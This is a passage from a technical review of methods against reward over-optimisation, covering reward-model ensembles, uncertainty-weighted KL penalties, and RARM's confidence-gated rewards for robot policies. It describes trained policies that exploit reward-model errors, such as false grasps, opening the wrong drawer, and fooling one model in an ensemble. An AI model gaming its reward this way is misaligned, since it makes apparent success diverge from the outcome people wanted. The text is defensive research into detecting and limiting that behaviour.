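| Single model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Five models, mean | 896 | 47.0% |
| Five models, minimum | 896 | 50.3% |
| Five models, penalty for disagreement | 896 | 47.8% |
| One model with several outputs | 832 | 40.7% |
| Sun and colleagues' method | 960 | 54.7% |

The ensembles delayed the decline by 256 steps but hardly changed how good the policy became. The delay still helps a developer who can't measure the true outcome and has to guess when to stop training.

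Sun and colleagues also tested the assumption behind penalising disagreement, that an ensemble disagrees more on unfamiliar material. Their ensemble disagreed about as much on ordinary chat as on mathematics, legal questions, and text in Chinese and Japanese. Their own method uses a single network that outputs a mean and a spread for each answer, and the penalty depends on how much this distribution overlaps with those of other answers. This overlap-based measure rose on the unfamiliar sets.

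Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, use disagreement to set the strength of the KL penalty separately for each answer. If $\hat R$ is the estimated reward and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the estimate, the best policy is

$$\pi^\star(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat R(y)}{\beta\,\sigma^2(y)}\right).$$

In a toy problem with three options, this kind of caution cut the chance of ending up worse than the starting policy from 39% to 0.15%. In the language-model experiments, where 80 policies were trained with each method, the cautious method's results varied less from run to run.

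Both the toy problem and the theory assume that errors are random and independent. Suppose two answers both have an estimated reward of 0.8, with variances of 0.01 and 0.04. At $\beta = 10$, the formula increases the first answer's probability relative to the second by a factor of about 400. If the reward models agree on the first answer because they all make the same mistake, the formula suggests that this method would amplify the mistake far more than an ordinary KL penalty would.

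### Choosing what people should label

Embodied agents have used reward ensembles for years, mostly to choose what to ask people. In the 2017 system from OpenAI and DeepMind that produced the false grasp, an ensemble helped select which pairs of clips to show them. PEBBLE, a method for simulated robots that Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel introduced in 2021, can use an ensemble in the same way. It also needs fewer labels because the agent explores before any feedback arrives and because, as Wan and colleagues describe, the method rescores stored experience whenever the reward model changes.

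This use selects behaviours on which the models disagree for closer inspection, whereas a cautious reward steers the policy away from them. Success in choosing questions is therefore weak evidence that a cautious reward will work, since a reward model can learn faster from well-chosen questions even if the policy trains on its uncorrected score. Both uses also miss errors that all the models share. If every model accepts the false grasp, that clip shows no sign of uncertainty, so the system won't prioritise it for human review.

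*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) applies the selection idea to VLAs. It compares several measures for choosing which demonstrations to add to the training data, but doesn't use any of them to change a reward. Some of the measures score the disagreement between two separately trained policies.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) lowers the reward when an ensemble of value networks, which predict future reward, disagree. It applies a second discount when simulated human raters disagree. The method reduced incidents of reward hacking by up to 93.6% in grid worlds and simulated walking tasks. These agents are much simpler than a VLA, and disagreement between value networks measures uncertainty about future reward, which can be low even when the reward itself is wrong.

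### Withholding reward without a confident match

A single reward model can also be cautious. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RARM*, built one that compares the robot's last five frames with every short clip from one successful demonstration of the task. It works in three steps:

1. Find the demonstration clip that best matches the recent frames. A clip 60% of the way through the demonstration stands for progress of 0.6.
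2. Check whether the match is strong enough, using a threshold for each clip calculated by comparing the demonstration with itself.
3. Give a reward of 1 if the match passes and progress is higher than ever before in the attempt. Otherwise give nothing.

The robot receives no reward for hovering at one stage or for reaching a scene that resembles nothing in the demonstration. In one pair of cloth-folding attempts, the failed attempt collected half as much reward as the successful one, but 1.89 times as much without the confidence check. With Robometer under the same counting rule, the failed attempt collected 88% as much as the successful one.

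Yang and colleagues then used DSRL to steer π0 on a two-armed robot, with 90 training attempts per task. The table gives successes out of 30 test attempts:

| Task | Before training | Success signal only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Hand over object | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

RARM did best on every task, and its lead in folding clothes is far too large to be luck. On the hand-over task, Robometer's detailed score did worse than a bare success signal. But these results don't isolate the effect of caution, because RARM also had a demonstration of each task to compare with. Yang and colleagues tested the confidence check separately on only two tasks, both in simulation, where removing it lowered success. Every method in the simulated runs also received the true success signal,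 which limits how far a policy could drift towards false successes.

The experiments report only success rates. They do not track RARM's score against the true outcome during training, or count failures such as moving the wrong object, so they do not measure over-optimisation. The obvious way to test a cautious ensemble is to fine-tune a VLA on several reward models at once while tracking both the reward score and the true outcome, but no such test seems to have been published.

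### Averaging Robometer and RoboReward

CriticHack's data allow a prediction of how one such test would turn out. Luo and colleagues scored the starting drawer policy's rollouts with both Robometer and RoboReward 8B, on a scale from 0 to 1. They fine-tuned on each model separately, so the last row of this table is a calculation from their averages, and what follows from it is an inference:

| Reward | Wrong drawer | Success | All rollouts |
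|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Mean of the two | 0.78 | 0.795 | 0.555 |

Since 0.78 is well above the overall average of 0.555, the growth rule predicts that training on the mean would still make the robot open the wrong drawer more often. Changing the weights would not help, because wrong-drawer rollouts score above average under both models and therefore under any weighted mean of their scores.

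Calculating the average minimum exactly would require both scores for every rollout, because the two models may be wrong about different rollouts, but each model's average score still limits what it can be. For two scores between 0 and 1, the smaller is at least their sum minus 1, so the minimum averages at least $0.61 + 0.95 - 1 = 0.56$ over wrong-drawer rollouts. Over all rollouts, it can't average more than Robometer's 0.32. Because the wrong-drawer average is higher than the overall average, the rule predicts growth here too.

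A penalty for disagreement would do little, because the two models disagree less about wrong-drawer rollouts than about the others. Their average scores differ by 0.34 for wrong-drawer rollouts and by 0.47 over all rollouts. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the same kind of bound puts wrong-drawer rollouts at 0.72 or more and the overall average at 0.53 or less. All these predictions are for weak optimisation.

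An ensemble needs at least one member that scores the failure low, as Luo and colleagues' verifier did. Robometer and the older image-language model LIV might make a better pair than Robometer and RoboReward, since the two mostly led to wrong-object failures on different tasks in the runs with a frozen network. Before training on any combination, developers can run Luo and colleagues' check on the combined score, which requires no further scoring once every member has scored the starting rollouts.

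### What caution costs

At two bytes per parameter, Robometer takes up about 8 GB of memory, and the larger of Lee and colleagues' two RoboReward models takes up about 16 GB. An ensemble of five models the size of the larger RoboReward would need about 80 GB, in addition to the memory for the policy. One of Luo and colleagues' training runs has 5,040 rollouts, so five reward models would produce 25,200 scores if each model scored each rollout once. If each model scored each rollout 30 times, as a progress reward might require, they would produce 756,000.

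In Eisenstein and colleagues' comparison, ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they shared the same pretraining. Fine-tuning RoboReward's base model five times with different seeds would produce the weaker kind, but few robotics groups could afford to pretrain five vision-language models. They could start from models by different companies, but even these can share blind spots, as the three reward models that Tian and colleagues tested did.

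Ensembles take less compute when their members share most of one network. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a language reward model with three output layers reached about the same gold score as three full models. Sun and colleagues got much worse results from a different design with several outputs, which peaked lower than a single ordinary model. Outputs that share a network also seem likely to make the same errors.

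Caution also hinders learning when the policy finds a correct method that some reward models don't recognise. Suppose five models each wrongly reject 10% of successes, independently. Using the minimum of their scores then rejects 41% of successes. If the policy succeeds in 5% of attempts, the chance that a GRPO group of eight contains a rewarded success falls from 34% with a perfect reward to 21%. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, raising the penalty coefficient from 10 to 50 stopped the policy from learning a stable strategy. In RARM, too strict a threshold suppressed useful progress.

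RARM's threshold allows some variation. When Yang and colleagues pushed a simulated arm 10 cm off course mid-attempt, the policy trained with RARM still succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 96% when undisturbed. But the policy recovered by returning to the demonstrated method. A robot that pushed a can into place instead of lifting it as demonstrated might earn no reward, even if its owner would be satisfied with either method.

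When the reward models disagree about a rollout, the policy may have found a new solution or a new way of fooling one of the models. A person who watches the rollout can often tell which, so it makes sense to reduce the reward for disputed rollouts and also send them for labelling. The policy then avoids such rollouts only until the reward models have learned from the labels.
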